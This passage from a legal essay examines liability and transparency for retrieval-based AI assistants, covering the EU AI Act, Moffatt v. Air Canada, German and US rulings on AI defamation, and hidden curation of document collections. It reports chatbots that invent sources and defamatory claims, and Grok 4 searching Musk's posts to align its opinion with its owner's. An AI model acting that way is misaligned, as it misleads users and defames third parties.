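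Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets data-quality rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. The "training, validation and testing data sets" for these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Providers must also record where the data came from and check it for gaps and harmful biases.

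The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Retrieving documents doesn't change those parameters, so Article 10 probably does not cover a corpus that a system only searches. It would cover the same documents if a provider used them to train the embedder of a high-risk system. A corpus might also count as testing data while the provider uses it to evaluate the system, but documents added later would not clearly count.

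Retrieved passages fit better under the Act's definition of "input data", which is data that a system receives or directly acquires and uses to produce an output. Article 26 requires an organisation that deploys a high-risk system to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. This standard is lower than Article 10's because it does not mention errors or completeness.

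The broader reading seems more convincing, although there is an argument against it in the Act's rules on logs for remote biometric identification. These list the "reference database" separately from the input data checked against it, so the drafters may have regarded a searchable collection as something other than input. But a biometric database only supplies a match for the face given as input, whereas a RAG system puts the retrieved text into the model's input.

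Official guidance offers some indirect support. In July 2025, the European Commission published a template for the training-data summaries that developers of general-purpose models must release. The accompanying notice treats data obtained through RAG as input during operation, which the summary doesn't have to cover unless the model learns from it. The notice concerns a different duty, so it doesn't settle what Article 26 requires. The German guidance classifies a RAG system as an AI system under the Act but doesn't discuss Article 10.

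Courts have had few chances to decide the question because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as lifts.

These rules would probably not help Brandt even after those dates, because an assistant that answers questions about local tradespeople is unlikely to count as high-risk. The association might have to comply if it used the same system to decide who qualifies for public housing assistance.

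### When the company's own page was right

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer concerns Air Canada, whose website also contained the correct information. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out such discounts after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied for the discount afterwards, and Air Canada refused.

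In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another.

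The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. Air Canada also gave the tribunal little information about how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence about retrieval in particular. The reasoning still applies easily to a closed collection. If the association's assistant wrongly told a tenant that the association would refund a repair, the association might have to pay even if the correct policy was in the index.

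### Defamation by AI search summaries

Moffatt was the user who relied on the answer. Brandt's position is different because the assistant made a false claim about her to other people. The regional court in Munich decided a similar dispute on 28 May 2026.

Google's AI Overview linked a publishing house and its subsidiary to subscription scams. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention either company. LG München I (2026) held Google directly liable because the overview was Google's own statement rather than a list of search results. Google had combined material from several pages in its own words and structure, and some of the claims appeared on none of the linked pages.

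The court rejected Google's argument that readers could check the links. The overview was complete and understandable by itself, so readers had no particular reason to check it. A feature that people had to verify each time would also be much less useful. The court gave Google's interest in free expression less weight because an algorithm rather than a person had formed the opinion.

The ruling matters for Brandt if the model confused her with Lena Brand, because the newspaper would then have said nothing false about her and she could not sue it for the accusation. The Munich judges cited this gap as a reason to hold Google responsible. They also found that Google could check a disputed overview against the source pages without contacting their publishers.

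The judges considered whether the duty to check should apply only after someone has complained. They didn't have to decide, because the publishers had complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

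Google later displayed different overviews, including one that distinguished the publisher from the dubious business. This did not end the case, because Google had not given a legally binding promise to stop and its system might generate the old claims again. The court therefore prohibited most of the disputed statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Brandt would need a similar assurance, since the system could give a correct answer one day and a false one the next.

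In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The ruling was not final in June, when Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google would appeal.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of AI search summaries. It reasoned that users understand them as summaries of other websites and that the search company only provides the technical framework, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) by the law firm Grünecker. The firm considers the Berlin court's reasoning more realistic and warns that the Munich approach could lead companies to suppress too much.

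The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Berlin case was a trademark and unfair competition dispute over imitation perfumes, according to kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*. Users may well understand that a summary draws on other sites, but this is a weak defence when none of those sites made the claim.

It is also unclear whether the Munich court's reasoning would apply to the housing association. The court stressed that only Google could influence its AI and the algorithms behind it. The association rents its model and search index, so it controls much less. But it chose to offer the assistant under its own name, and *Moffatt* suggests this may be enough to make it liable when a tenant relies on an answer.

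#### The American cases

Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for content that others provide. *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion featuring the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why the law does not protect content that AI generates. An assistant that quoted a newspaper word for word would be a harder case, because the newspaper would have provided the statement.

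The case most like Brandt's is that of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. Customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The government had never sued it. The company put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a judge ruled that it had acted too late and sent the case back to state court without deciding the defamation claim, according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026).

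The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has also sued Google, over 22 statements its chatbots made about him in 2025, including false accusations of sexual assault. The judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*; Adams, 2026). Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not decide that question. Delaware courts also apply a low standard at this stage, asking only whether success is reasonably conceivable.

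Starbuck alleges that the chatbots invented their sources as well as the accusations. If so, no curator could have prevented the harm by removing a document. Complaints also matter here because US law requires public figures to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and Starbuck says he had been alerting Google since December 2023.

In an earlier case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023 over a false ChatGPT answer, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist who asked the question had received a warning from ChatGPT that it could be wrong and had not believed the answer. The tenants, however, believed the answer about Brandt and acted on it. Brandt is also probably not a public figure, so she would have to prove less than Starbuck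 in an American court.

#### Product liability

A revised EU directive extends strict product liability to software, including AI, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it would not compensate Brandt for lost business. A tenant whose boiler exploded after the assistant gave dangerous advice might have a claim. But the directive's introductory text excludes the content of digital files from product liability. Courts will have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a defect in the software or only wrong information.

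### Neutrality rules for US government purchases

President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires language models bought by the US government to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, and critics consider the rule itself partisan.

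The White House budget office told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. Agencies have to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, documentation on the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way for users to report problems. They had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

The order does not mention retrieval. It defines a language model by its training, but its neutrality rule covers outputs, which a vendor can slant by filtering search results. An agency could therefore reasonably argue that a hidden list of excluded news sites breaks the rule. Enforcing the rule would be harder, because the order suggests that vendors can show compliance by disclosing the instructions they give the model, its specifications or its evaluations, and none of these has to reveal which sites a search leaves out.

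The larger gap is that the rule doesn't cover documents the government chooses itself. It binds vendors, so an agency could buy a neutral model and connect it to a one-sided collection. On America.gov, the duty would fall on the suppliers of Gemini and Grok. If the White House dropped every page that contradicted the president, neither supplier would have encoded a judgement in its model.

### What the public can learn about training and retrieval

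Developers now publish more about training than operators usually publish about retrieval. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave, including on contested political questions. System cards report how a model performed in safety tests before release. Outsiders can test a model against these documents, though the documents don't prove that it behaves as intended.

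The EU's training-data summaries add information about sources. Under the Commission's template, a developer lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. Brandt could learn from such a summary that a developer had scraped her local newspaper, but not whether the training data included the article or whether the model had learned anything from it.

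| Choice | What the public can usually see | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A summary of main sources | Individual documents and their weight |
| Intended behaviour | Published specifications, from some developers | Many detailed training instructions |
| Contents of a closed collection | A general description | Additions, removals and the reasons for them |
| Web search | Citations, and sometimes queries | Filters, ranking and excluded sites |

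GOV.UK Chat is more open than most closed systems because its documents are public and its official record lists a responsible official. A private operator does not have to publish anything comparable unless a law or contract requires it.

The right to challenge a choice is also uneven. Brandt can use data protection law to correct a document about her. A tenant who loses money by relying on the assistant can claim damages. The newspaper has no general right to appeal if the association excludes its site, and a tenant who finds the whole collection one-sided can often only send feedback. Public bodies are easier to challenge because courts can review many of their decisions and freedom of information laws may give access to the records behind them.

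Training offers even less opportunity for individual appeals. Anyone can criticise a published specification, but a user can't require the developer to retrain the model. The operator of a collection could reconsider one document without affecting the rest, so a proper appeal procedure would take little work compared with retraining.

### Imposing a viewpoint without a false statement

The law is much better at dealing with false claims than with omissions. Suppose the association also owns a repair company, and a manager removes Brandt from the collection's list of local heating engineers. The assistant then recommends three other firms, including the association's own. Every sentence in the answer is true and correctly cited. Brandt can't claim that the answer defames her, and tenants have no reason to look for her name.

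A government could use the same method by removing pages on how to challenge a benefit decision while keeping accurate pages on how to apply. The Chinese institute that built a knowledge base around official doctrine announced its purpose, but a government that wanted to avoid attention could say it was removing outdated material, which would often be true.

An owner could also impose a viewpoint through training, but a collection is easier to change briefly and for a small group. A developer that sells one model to many customers exposes it to many independent tests. The association could change its list for a single building and restore it a week later, and an outsider who tested the assistant the following month would find nothing unusual.

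Secrecy is harder to maintain when a product shows its searches. In July 2025, users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and saw it search for Elon Musk's posts about it before answering. xAI said the model had looked for the company's or Musk's position to align itself with it, and changed the model's instructions. The episode doesn't show that anyone planned this behaviour. But if xAI had hidden the searches, users could not have known whose opinion had informed the answer.

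An operator that wants outsiders to detect changes in the ranking has to record its ranking settings along with each addition and removal, because a published list of documents would not reveal those changes. The association could publish a dated entry for each change, with a reason such as "replaced by a newer rule" or "removed at a person's request". An entry for a removal at a person's request should not name the person. The manager who removed Brandt's name might leave out the entry, so the association could also send a copy of the full list to an outside auditor every night. The auditor could compare the copies with the public entries and ask why the name had disappeared.
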